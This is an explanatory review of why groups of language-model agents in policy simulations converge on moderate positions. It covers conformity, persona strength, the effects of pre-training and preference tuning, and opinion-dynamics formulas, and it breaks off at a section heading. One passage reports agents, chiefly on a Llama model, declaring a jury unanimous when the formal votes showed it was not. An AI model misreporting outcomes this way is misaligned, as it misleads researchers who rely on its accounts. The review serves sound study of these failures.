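# Simulated agreement among language-model agents: when a moderate consensus hides conflict and missing concerns

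## What simulated agreement is and how a group simulation works

In a group simulation, several language-model agents exchange messages over a number of rounds and then state their positions. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and an agent is a language model answering under its own set of instructions. Researchers use groups of agents to imitate juries, stakeholder meetings and citizens' assemblies, the panels of randomly selected residents that some governments convene to advise on policy. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes another use, in urban planning, where agents play a planner and local residents and discuss a land-use plan.

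Discussions among language-model agents often end with every agent endorsing a moderate position. How the agents reached that position determines whether it provides any information about the people they represent. Simulated agreement occurs when agents end up stating the same position although nothing has reconciled the reasons, interests or evidence behind it. Agents can also agree because an argument settled the matter, and the transcripts may read alike in both cases.

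### The parts of a simulation

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a group simulation with all the usual parts. Each agent first receives a persona, meaning the role, values or biography it is to speak for. Here the instruction describes the model as a South Korean citizen and gives age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and a short life story. Before any discussion, the agent privately answers a question by choosing between two positions, for example whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties or start with voluntary efforts. That choice is the agent's stance, the position it states on a question. In other studies, the stance may be a number or a ranking.

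Six agents, three on each side, then talk for three rounds, speaking once per round in random order. Each turn is a new request to the model that contains the persona, the issue, the two positions and the discussion so far, followed by an instruction to continue in two to four sentences. The program adds the reply to the transcript and includes the transcript in the next speaker's request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent receives what the others said only as text in its input. After each round, the researchers ask each agent the private question again, with the transcript inserted above the question, and keep the answers out of the conversation.

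Other studies design the simulation differently. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) used five agents and two rounds. Before and after the rounds, each agent filled in a survey, rating considerations (values, facts or arguments that bear on a choice) and separately ranking policies. The transit-planning study *AGORA* (2026) ran its agents through proposal, critique, vote and revision to see how sensitive the outcome is to changes in the set-up. It does not claim that the agents behave like real people.

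A simulation needs to collect votes through a separate question rather than infer them from the dialogue. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, gave twelve agents the personalities of the jurors in a well-known film and asked for a formal vote every twelve turns. Some agents, chiefly those running on a Llama model, declared the jury unanimous in the dialogue when the votes showed it was not. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict, so agents do not always drift toward agreement. The set-up probably matters a good deal, because most of the juror personas included an initial vote, and Jang and colleagues found that one line restating an agent's starting side in its first turn sharply reduced later changes of side in all six models they tested. Assigned votes cannot be the whole explanation, since five of the six juries without them also hung.

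### Questions with an answer and questions of value

When a question has an answer that someone can check, such as a sum or a line in a statute, convergence may be the goal, because the agents are supposed to find one another's mistakes. Agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of one model that have read each other's answers are not independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating agents with the same agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was slightly more accurate than the initial majority vote, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than after solitary reconsideration.

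Whether a city should uproot some households to build more homes, by contrast, is a question with no correct answer to check against, and people who know all the facts still disagree about it. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, argues that simulating such a dispute is useful because it shows which perspectives favour which options and why, so the simulation loses its value if the agents converge. Sela calls this failure artificial consensus. Flechtner adds that good deliberation can leave people opposed on the policy but with a shared understanding of why they disagree, which political scientists call meta-consensus.

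Human groups sometimes agree for good reasons, so convergence on value questions shouldn't always be treated as failure. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set a more workable condition, counting consensus in a debate's favour only when it comes from reasoned interaction rather than conformity, fatigue or coercion. Most real disputes also mix value questions with other kinds, which makes it harder to tell what an agreement is based on.

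### A housing dispute

Suppose a city wants to renovate a row of old apartment blocks and add floors to them. The tenants would have to move out during construction. An official sets up five agents to represent the tenants' union, the building owners' association, a construction firm, the city housing office and a group of neighbours. In the private first round, the union and the neighbours oppose the plan, the owners and the firm support it, and the housing office leans towards it. In its first message, the union agent says that a right to return at the old rent is non-negotiable. Three rounds later, all five agents endorse "a phased pilot with safeguards".

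The vote count does not show three problems with the agreement. The union agent voted for the final text even though it contains no right to return. The housing office's agent uses "safeguards" to mean that no household leaves before a replacement flat is ready, while the owners' agent uses it to mean that owners may withdraw if costs pass a limit. People who rent rooms in the blocks without a written lease have no agent.

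A moderately worded agreement can still favour one side. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions of equal authority, found that a response can qualify as a compromise and still be much closer to one instruction than the other. When models were told both to use plain language and to give quantitative detail, many responses contained far fewer figures than when models were given only the quantitative instruction. Similarly, a phased pilot sounds conciliatory but still starts the building work, so the neighbours who wanted no work have lost.

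The split over "safeguards" can be measured. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask raters whether a text permits a concrete case and whether it prohibits it, then combine each rater's two answers into a judgement between 0 (prohibits) and 1 (permits). If m is the mean judgement across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4m(1 − m). It is 0 when everyone gives the same definite verdict and 1 when the raters split evenly. Suppose an owner stops work in the eighth month because costs have passed the limit, with tenants still in temporary flats. If the owners' agent says the pilot permits this and the housing office's agent says the pilot prohibits it, m is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1. Averaging over many cases gives a score for the whole text, which is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other texts judged by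 the same raters on the same cases.

Vagueness can be useful. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of diplomats who leave clauses open so that states with divergent interests can sign. The diplomats know what they are postponing, but people who share a label may wrongly believe they agree. Vague wording may also attract less support than expected. When Dong and colleagues scored statements from two large public discussions, the more ambiguous ones did not attract broader support. They seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents.

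### Five sources of agreement, and one absence

At least five explanations fit the union agent's final vote, and they can operate together.

One possibility is that a reason persuaded the union agent. Suppose the housing office's message cited a city ordinance that already guarantees return at the old rent, making the union's condition redundant. If that reason changed the agent's position, the agent should stay opposed in a rerun that omits the ordinance or replaces it with one about parking.

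Another possible cause of agreement is a shared model prior, the position a model tends to give when asked directly, with no persona or discussion. If one model runs all five agents and its direct answer is a phased pilot, each agent may have reverted to that answer. Sela identifies this shared bias as one of two causes of artificial consensus. The other is "debate capture", in which majority arguments lead an agent to abandon the minority view it was supposed to hold.

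A return to the model's prior does not explain all of this movement, however. Jang and colleagues reran their discussions as sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. In five of six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place as the groups that had talked. Much of the movement therefore did not require peers. Yet on one question about housing support, GPT-4.1-mini without a persona essentially never chose the first option, while its groups finished with about four of six agents on that option from every starting line-up.

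Conformity is a switch to a peer's answer that an agent would not have made without seeing that answer. To separate conformity from persuasion, a researcher can show the union agent how the others voted but withhold their arguments. Agents do not simply follow the group, though. When Jang and colleagues presented the same counter-argument under different labels, fewer agents switched sides when it was attributed to "another participant" than when it had no source. Between 81% and 93% switched when it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn.

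Agents also change their answers when asked again without any new information. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this alongside the effects of peers. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. Wherever they disagreed, each agent answered again under three parallel conditions, which were alone, with the peers' answers only, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. In 1,923 of 5,200 agent-question pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In another 960, the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's when shown only the peers' answers. In 487, the agent changed its answer only when it could also see the peers' reasoning.

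The last group is the closest the data come to showing persuasion, but more of its changes went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146). The rates for one model can't be assumed to hold for another, since the share of answers that changed when a model worked alone ranged from 12% to 74% across models on the same benchmark. On Jang and colleagues' policy questions, their main model changed 16% of its answers when the survey was repeated without any discussion. Researchers have to subtract such changes before attributing any effect to discussion.

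Information can be lost without any agent changing its mind. The union stated its condition in its first message, but no agent replied to it. Later messages reduced the condition to "concerns about displacement", and the option on the final ballot mentioned neither return nor rent. A record of votes looks the same whether an agent gave up its objection or the objection dropped out of the text. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) encountered this problem in a simulated constitution-making body that included an adversarial persona, the Hegemon. With one model, the Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions, but with another it voted for every provision in every session. The study describes such personas as silently capitulating, but the votes alone don't show why.

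The omission of the informal tenants is a separate fault. Their interest in staying housed is an unmodelled concern, meaning one that no agent, fact list or option in the simulation represents. The reruns described above cannot reveal it because they all use the same five agents and the same options. Flechtner observes that measures of discussion quality and outcome have this limit too, because they assess the deliberation among those present. Even a perfectly reasoned agreement among the five would leave the informal tenants out, and someone would have to look at who lives in the blocks to find them.

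### What "belief" can mean for an agent

Saying that an agent was persuaded suggests that it had a belief to change. Philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything in a full sense, but researchers can study simulated agreement without settling this, because they need only properties that an observer can test.

One test is whether an agent's answers stay stable when the question is reworded. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of them screening for kidney disease, and framed each case in 16 different prompts. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the prediction ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. It was much less accurate for weaker models. All of these cases depended on an unknown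 fact, and models may behave differently on value questions. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that changes of framing shifted how much weight models gave to truthfulness relative to consequences, even though the lie and its effects stayed the same. For the union agent, the test would be to ask about the right to return in several phrasings and see whether the agent keeps its condition in all of them.

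A second property is that the stance should respond to evidence, moving when a relevant fact changes and in the direction the fact supports. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) builds this in by computing the stance outside the language model. Each argument has a strength s between 0 and 1. With all weights set to 1, the program adds ln(1 + s) for every supporting argument, subtracts the same quantity for every opposing one, and converts the total L into a stance of 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1, which runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). An agent with one supporting argument of strength 0.5 ends at 0.2. So does an agent with a supporting argument of strength 1 and an opposing one of strength 1/3, so the stance alone doesn't show that the second agent still has an objection. The rule defines belief within a simulation and is not evidence of how an unaided model forms beliefs.

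It is harder to establish whether agents' stated reasons fit their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80.4% of the time. But the attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one identified by the statistical model in only 61% of cases. Some of that mismatch may come from the statistical model itself. Batra and colleagues found that in debates, between 48.5% and 65.4% of changed answers, depending on the model, were already recoverable before the agent had written any of its own reasoning. If the union agent cites the ordinance to explain its vote, it may have come up with that explanation after making its choice.

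A model that passes one test of its beliefs may fail another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checked whether a model's action helps predict the outcome beyond the probability the model stated. If it does, the stated probability left out some information. Models that did well on such checks did not necessarily obey the rules of probability. It also matters whose belief a test measures. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model, a single run of it with a particular text in its input, and the persona, and they found that the inferred belief shifts as a run's reasoning unfolds. After three rounds, the union agent is a run with a long transcript in its input, and its answers may differ from those it gave at the start and from those the same model gives without a persona.

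## Whether next-token training explains moderate answers

One explanation attributes the phased pilot to the training of the model behind the agents rather than to their discussion, but its reasoning doesn't hold for the way developers of language models score errors. A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to this explanation, a middling guess is rarely far wrong, so a model penalized for every error will settle on the middle. That is true for some other ways of scoring errors.

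### What log loss rewards

In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, the model is scored by log loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that follows had probability q, the loss is −ln q, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 3.00 nats for 0.05.

Suppose that 45% of the texts about the renovation plan argue for it, 45% argue against it and 10% propose a compromise. A model that gives the three kinds exactly these probabilities has an average loss of −(0.45 ln 0.45 + 0.45 ln 0.45 + 0.10 ln 0.10), or 0.95 nats. A model that puts 90% on compromise and 5% on each side has a loss of 0.11 nats when the text is a compromise and 3.00 nats on the other 90% of texts, for an average of 2.71 nats. Matching the texts' probabilities gives the lowest average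 loss, because the average loss equals 0.95 plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the texts' distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are the same.

Training on one token at a time doesn't change this. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so minimising the sum of the token losses is the same as minimising the loss on the whole text.

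The intuition that a model should guess the middle comes from problems in which it must output a single number. Suppose −1 means opposing the plan, 0 means compromise and 1 means supporting it. Squared loss rewards guessing the mean, and absolute loss rewards guessing the median. If 45% of writers are for the plan, 45% are against and 10% want compromise, both are 0, even though only one writer in ten holds that position. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 1. In both cases, log loss rewards the model for reproducing all three shares.

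Pre-training loss alone therefore does not produce a median answer. It could produce a moderate model if most of what people wrote on a subject were moderate, but the cause would be the texts, not the loss. A base model (a model as pre-training leaves it) is not necessarily moderate either. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested one that gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of held-out political survey questions.

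### From probabilities to a transcript

A model that matched the texts on the renovation would argue for the plan in 45% of runs and against it in another 45%. Its answers can still become more moderate during decoding, when a program turns the model's probabilities into words. The usual setting for this step is the temperature T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the top one.

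Suppose half of the texts in each camp and all of the compromise texts open with "While", as in "While the tenants' worries are real, the city needs homes". The rest open with "Yes" or "No". "While" has a probability of 55%, and "Yes" and "No" have 22.5% each. A program that always picks the most likely token will begin every reply with "While", and one that samples at a temperature of 0.5 will do so in 75% of replies.

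But a text with a conciliatory opening may still take a side. Of the texts that open with "While", 41% go on to support the plan, 41% oppose it and 18% propose a compromise. If a single later token decides among these stances, a temperature of 0.5 makes compromise less likely at that token, and compromise falls from 10% of all replies to about 7%. Low temperature can therefore make agents sound more moderate while making moderate stances rarer. This calculation uses an invented distribution, and in real texts many tokens can affect the stance, but it is a reason not to infer an agent's stance from its tone.

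The transcript may affect how moderate the answers are more than the sampling temperature does. A model trained to predict text also learns how discussions continue, and a discussion in which people have begun to concede points is more likely to end in compromise. Suppose one discussion in ten ends in compromise, and a remark such as "I can see the merit in that" is three times as common in those discussions as in the others. If each remark counts as independent evidence, the probability of a compromise is 25% after one such remark, 50% after two and 75% after three. Good prediction could thus lead a group to agree even when the same model, asked once and alone, would not give a moderate answer.

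That step is also an inference. Measurements of group convergence are consistent with it but don't rule out other causes. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents' final positions had a mean similarity of 0.892 after seven rounds, higher than after three. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Both studies used models that had further training after pre-training, and that training could have caused the same behaviour.

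Weak personas would add to the effect, since an agent whose persona barely changes its answers falls back on the model prior. The evidence that personas are weak is mixed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 questions from a US survey of economic opinion. Each model answered in free text as a member of a given group, such as Democrats or very conservative people, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. In the base models, differences between groups were about 70% as large as among real respondents, so the personas did have a weak effect. In the tuned models, the differences were about twice as large as among real respondents.

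That second result is hard to reconcile with a general pull towards the middle. Some of the exaggeration may come from a lack of variety within each group. If every simulated Democrat gives one answer and every simulated Republican another, the two groups look further apart than real ones, whose answers overlap. Even so, a tuned model that speaks for the tenants' union may well start with exaggerated union positions rather than moderate ones.

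### How further training can move the answer

After pre-training, developers usually train the model on example replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They typically use log loss again, but on a much narrower collection of text. If the people who write the examples answer contested questions by surveying both sides, a model that matches the examples will do the same. In this limited sense, next-token training can teach moderation directly.

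Preference tuning works differently. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a reward R that predicts those judgements, and train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. In the standard form, the model maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

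original probability × exp(R/β).

The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from the original. Suppose compromise answers earn 1.5 more reward than answers on either side and β is 0.5. Their probability is multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, before rescaling, and compromise rises from 10% of answers to 69%. But an advantage of 1.5 is large. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to turn comparisons into rewards, it means raters choose the compromise over a one-sided answer 82% of the time.

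*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this formula, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the original model, whatever the value of β. If raters were indifferent between the three kinds of answer, the split would therefore stay at 45, 45 and 10. But with β at 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even training that works perfectly would then end in mode collapse, in which a model gives only one or a few of many acceptable answers.

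Other studies disagree about what the KL term does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the KL term prevents collapse, because every answer that had some probability at the start keeps some. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward objective, with the KL term only opposing that pressure. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse, since an answer can keep a probability of one in 10⁴³ and still never appear in a simulation.

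The preference-tuning formula makes higher-reward answers more likely, whether or not they are moderate. Tuning therefore leads to moderation only if raters prefer moderate answers or developers combine the raters' judgements in a way that rewards such answers.

### What raters reward

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour typical text, meaning wording that is familiar and easy to predict. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from a dataset of human ratings, with both replies in each pair answering the same prompt and having the same correctness score. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They modelled the reward as including α times the log of the base model's probability, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct replies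 can still differ in other ways, so part of this preference may be for clarity rather than typicality.

With that term added to the reward, the tuned probabilities of answers of equal merit are proportional to their original probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Because this exponent is above 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

Typicality bias explains a loss of variety but not moderation, because it strengthens the model's most common answer, which may be a phased pilot on some policy questions and a partisan position on others. In the housing example, with α at 0.57 and β again at 0.5, the exponent is 2.14, and compromise falls from 10% of answers to 2%. If compromise had made up 60% of the texts, with 20% on each side, the same exponent would have raised it to 84%.

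Pooling the judgements of people who disagree produces moderate answers more directly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something that affects a rater's choice, such as the rater's identity, is missing from the data used to fit the reward. They call this hidden context. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

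Suppose the raters divide as the texts do. The 45% who support the plan and the 45% who oppose it all rank compromise second, while the remaining 10% rank it first and split evenly on the other two. Compromise then beats both support and opposition by 55% to 45%, because the raters who favor it are joined by those on the opposite side. Support and opposition tie with each other. Averaged over its two rivals, compromise wins 55% of comparisons, and each of the others wins 47.5%. The learned reward is therefore highest for compromise, even though only 10% of raters ranked it first.

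The ranking alone doesn't determine how much the model will change. A 55% majority corresponds to a reward advantage of only 0.20 in the Bradley–Terry model. That advantage would raise compromise from 10% of answers to 14% if β were 0.5, or to 86% if β were 0.05. The result also depends on how raters divide. If 60% supported the plan and 30% opposed it, the supporting answer would have the highest Borda count. If both camps thought a half-finished renovation was worse than either alternative, compromise would rank last.

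A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college advice to high-school students, mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so tuning removes information that a minority badly needs. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would instead recover an answer's average value across users, which gives intense preferences more weight. The two methods agree when raters' differences are spread the same way across all answers, so pooling doesn't always distort the result.

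Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a real preference dataset that combines judgements about helpfulness with judgements about avoiding harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model fitted to the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model fitted to the harm judgements and 25.1% for a model fitted to both. Pooling thus gave an intermediate result, although the conflict was between two instructions to raters, not between political camps. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether raters reward compromise on policy questions.

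If pooling raters' preferences helps cause moderate answers, separating the raters should reduce the pull towards a common answer. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examined this case using synthetic feedback based on the separate answers of Democrats and Republicans to 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most. Feedback from politically sorted users can drive models apart, so whether learning from preferences leads to the centre depends on whose preferences a developer combines.

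### Base models and tuned models compared

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is the most direct way to separate the effect of pre-training from that of later stages. In most such comparisons, the tuned model's answers are clearly less varied. There is less evidence that tuning also makes answers more neutral.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce one answer per request from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 requests for each task and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of the answers and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The mean distance over five tasks was larger in the tuned models than in their base models, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and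 from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every intermediate version, the distance rose at each stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

A version of Qwen that had received trillions more tokens of ordinary next-token pre-training, mostly for coding, scored 0.168, against 0.203 for the original base model. Training Qwen to follow instructions narrowed its answers, but this extra pre-training did not. The Mistral model complicates any explanation based on raters alone, because its developers say it had only supervised fine-tuning.

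A model whose answers have narrowed can settle at one end of the scale instead of the middle. When Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to choose 1 in half of its answers and 5 in the other half, it chose 1 every time.

Survey questions gave a similar result. GPT-4o answered 100 combinations of a persona and a question 50 times each, and for 57 of them it gave the same answer every time. Raising the temperature did little, because on the artificial tasks the model often gave its top answer so much probability that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, far above the maximum of 2. The model still had information about how opinion divides. Its estimate of the whole distribution of survey answers, made in a single request, was at a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 personas. An official could therefore estimate how residents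 divide more accurately by asking the model for percentages than by polling its agents.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that the base model's simulated answers were closer to those of real respondents in all three pairs of base and tuned models. The overlap in word pairs among the tuned models' replies was 8 to 14 times that among the base models' replies. The tuned models were generally better at estimating percentages when asked directly.

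Studies disagree on which training stage reduces diversity most. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and some models' output is more varied than that of the people they should match. It is therefore too strong to say that preference tuning causes diversity to collapse in general, even if it does in many models.

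*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested political stances in three model families and found that tuned models gave neutral responses more often than base models in all three. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The study suggests that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may be responsible for this shift towards the middle. However, more than three quarters of the tuned models' responses in each family were not neutral.

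Base models are hard to test this way because they continue text and may not answer the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the OLMo base model responded "no" all 1,222 times, whatever the question, so its lack of neutral answers did not show a range of opinion. Some of the differences between base and tuned models may reflect whether the model could handle the question format.

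### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that different developers' models have settled on similar answers. If so, a mixed-model group offers less protection against simulated agreement than it seems to. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, collected 50 replies per request from each model, and compared the replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page.

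Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that sharing a subject and a format is enough to make answers to the same request resemble one another. They collected pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain the whole effect. Without human replies to the same requests, we can't tell whether models are more alike than human writers would be.

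The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of replies from 15 newer models, followed by many rarer images. They accept that the replies are concentrated but dispute that the alternatives have vanished, and they showed that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The example also shows how homogeneity differs from moderation, since a river is the most familiar metaphor for time but does not lie between the others in any sense.

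Policy simulations suggest that differences between models still matter. In Sela's experiments, seven evaluators with assigned values read the same debate and ranked three options without seeing one another's rankings. On a child-welfare question, an index of how much their first choices clustered on one option was 70.9% when all seven ran on the same model and 46.1% when they ran on different ones. On a housing question, it fell from 46.0% to 22.9%. However, Sela matched each model to the role whose characteristic vocabulary it used most, so some of the added disagreement may come from better matching of models to roles rather than from the variety of models.

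### The form of the claim that survives

The evidence doesn't directly support the claim about middling guesses, but it does support a narrower one, that training after pre-training often leaves a model with a few favoured answers and makes neutral answers to political questions more common. Agents that share such a model start with similar habits of wording and judgement, even if their personas initially make them disagree. If the favoured answer is a compromise, several agents can reach it without any of them weighing the others' reasons. The same process would produce agreement on a partisan position if that were the favoured answer.

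Next-token prediction may still contribute to agreement during the discussion, because a transcript that already contains concessions can make further ones likely. To test this, researchers would need to run the same discussion with matched base and tuned models, once from a conciliatory opening and once from a hostile one. If the base-model agents also drifted into agreement after the conciliatory opening, preference tuning could not be the whole cause. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to later work. They also note that developers of the most capable models do not release the base versions, so for now researchers can run the comparison only on open models.

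## Mathematical models of how agents' opinions converge

A group of agents may settle on a phased pilot because the agents averaged their starting positions, or because the language model behind them drew each agent towards the model's prior. Both processes can lead to the same final vote, but their results should differ when the agents start from other positions. Social scientists had formulas for group opinion long before language models existed, and researchers have now fitted several of them to groups of agents. The formulas represent a stance as a number. In the housing dispute, 0 means complete opposition to the renovation and 100 means unconditional support.

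### Averaging, with and without stubbornness

In the simplest formula, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it can see, including its own:

x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

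Suppose the tenants' union starts at 10, the housing office at 60 and the owners at 80, and each agent puts a weight of one half on its own opinion and one quarter on each of the others. After one round they are at 40, 52.5 and 57.5. After two rounds they are at 47.5, 50.6 and 51.9, and they continue to approach 50, the mean of their starting opinions. If everyone gave the owners more weight than the union, the group would settle above 50.

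Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness in 1990. In their formula, an agent takes a share g of its next opinion from the weighted average and the rest from the opinion it started with:

x_i(t + 1) = g Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − g) x_i(0)

With g at 0.5, the three agents settle at about 27, 56 and 67. They have moved closer together but still disagree.

Under either formula, every agent's opinion stays within the range of the starting opinions, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers being averaged. In this example, that range is 10 to 80. Bounded-confidence formulas, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own, have the same limit because they only change which opinions are averaged.

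Averaging produces moderate agreement by arithmetic alone. Under DeGroot's formula, the union agent moves from 10 to nearly 50, even though nobody has given it a reason to drop the right to return. So if agents average their opinions, the outcome depends on who was in the group, and we can't tell from it whether anyone deliberated.

### How far one agent moves another

The Belief Engine computes stances by a rule its designers chose. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) instead measures how unaided models respond to a neighbour. An agent with an opinion between 0 and 100 sees one neighbour's opinion and states a new one. Yang repeats this with different neighbour opinions, holding everything else fixed, and fits a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope of the line, called the coupling gain, is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion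 outright.

Over 20 repetitions, the coupling gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. Moving the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 would therefore shift a DeepSeek agent by about 26 points and a Claude agent by 9. Rewording the prompt changed these values little.

Replacing the neighbour with an unattributed number also made little difference. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number alone, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Coupling gain is thus a response to a number in the input, and we shouldn't read it as a measure of social pressure.

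### Groups that talk in sentences

Coupling gain measured with one neighbour was a poor predictor of how groups behaved. Yang ran five discussions for each model, each with six agents who wrote in ordinary sentences and read all the others. Claude's groups ended with an average spread of 3.0 points and GPT-5.5's with 4.6, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups ended with spreads of 59 to 76 points. Based on coupling gain, DeepSeek's agents should have converged most and Claude's least. Groups from three of the five models stayed divided, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that agents converge.

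The written discussions differed from the first test in two ways, both of which affect coupling. When a single neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. When five neighbours gave numbers instead of a single neighbour, Claude's coupling rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67.

Yang then measured the two changes together, as the pull that a group writing in sentences exerts on an agent who starts elsewhere. This group coupling was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three. A DeepSeek agent therefore moves in response to one neighbour but hardly at all in response to five. Formulas that simply add up or average neighbours' influences cannot produce this result, because if one neighbour has a positive effect, several neighbours with the same opinion must have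 one too. Yang suggests that agents may respond to whether their neighbours agree with one another, but did not test that explanation directly. The evidence for the reversal is also weak, with a rank correlation of −0.48 between the two kinds of coupling across 15 models (p = 0.07).

Group coupling predicted convergence. Across sixteen models, its correlation with the final spread of opinion was −0.70, so groups whose agents yielded more to a group tended to end closer together. Group coupling accounts for only about half of the variation, and one model, Mixtral, had high group coupling but stayed divided. The measure is also nearly a one-step version of convergence itself, so the correlation explains little about why agents yield. It is useful as a quick check before a long simulation.

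### The randomised-start test

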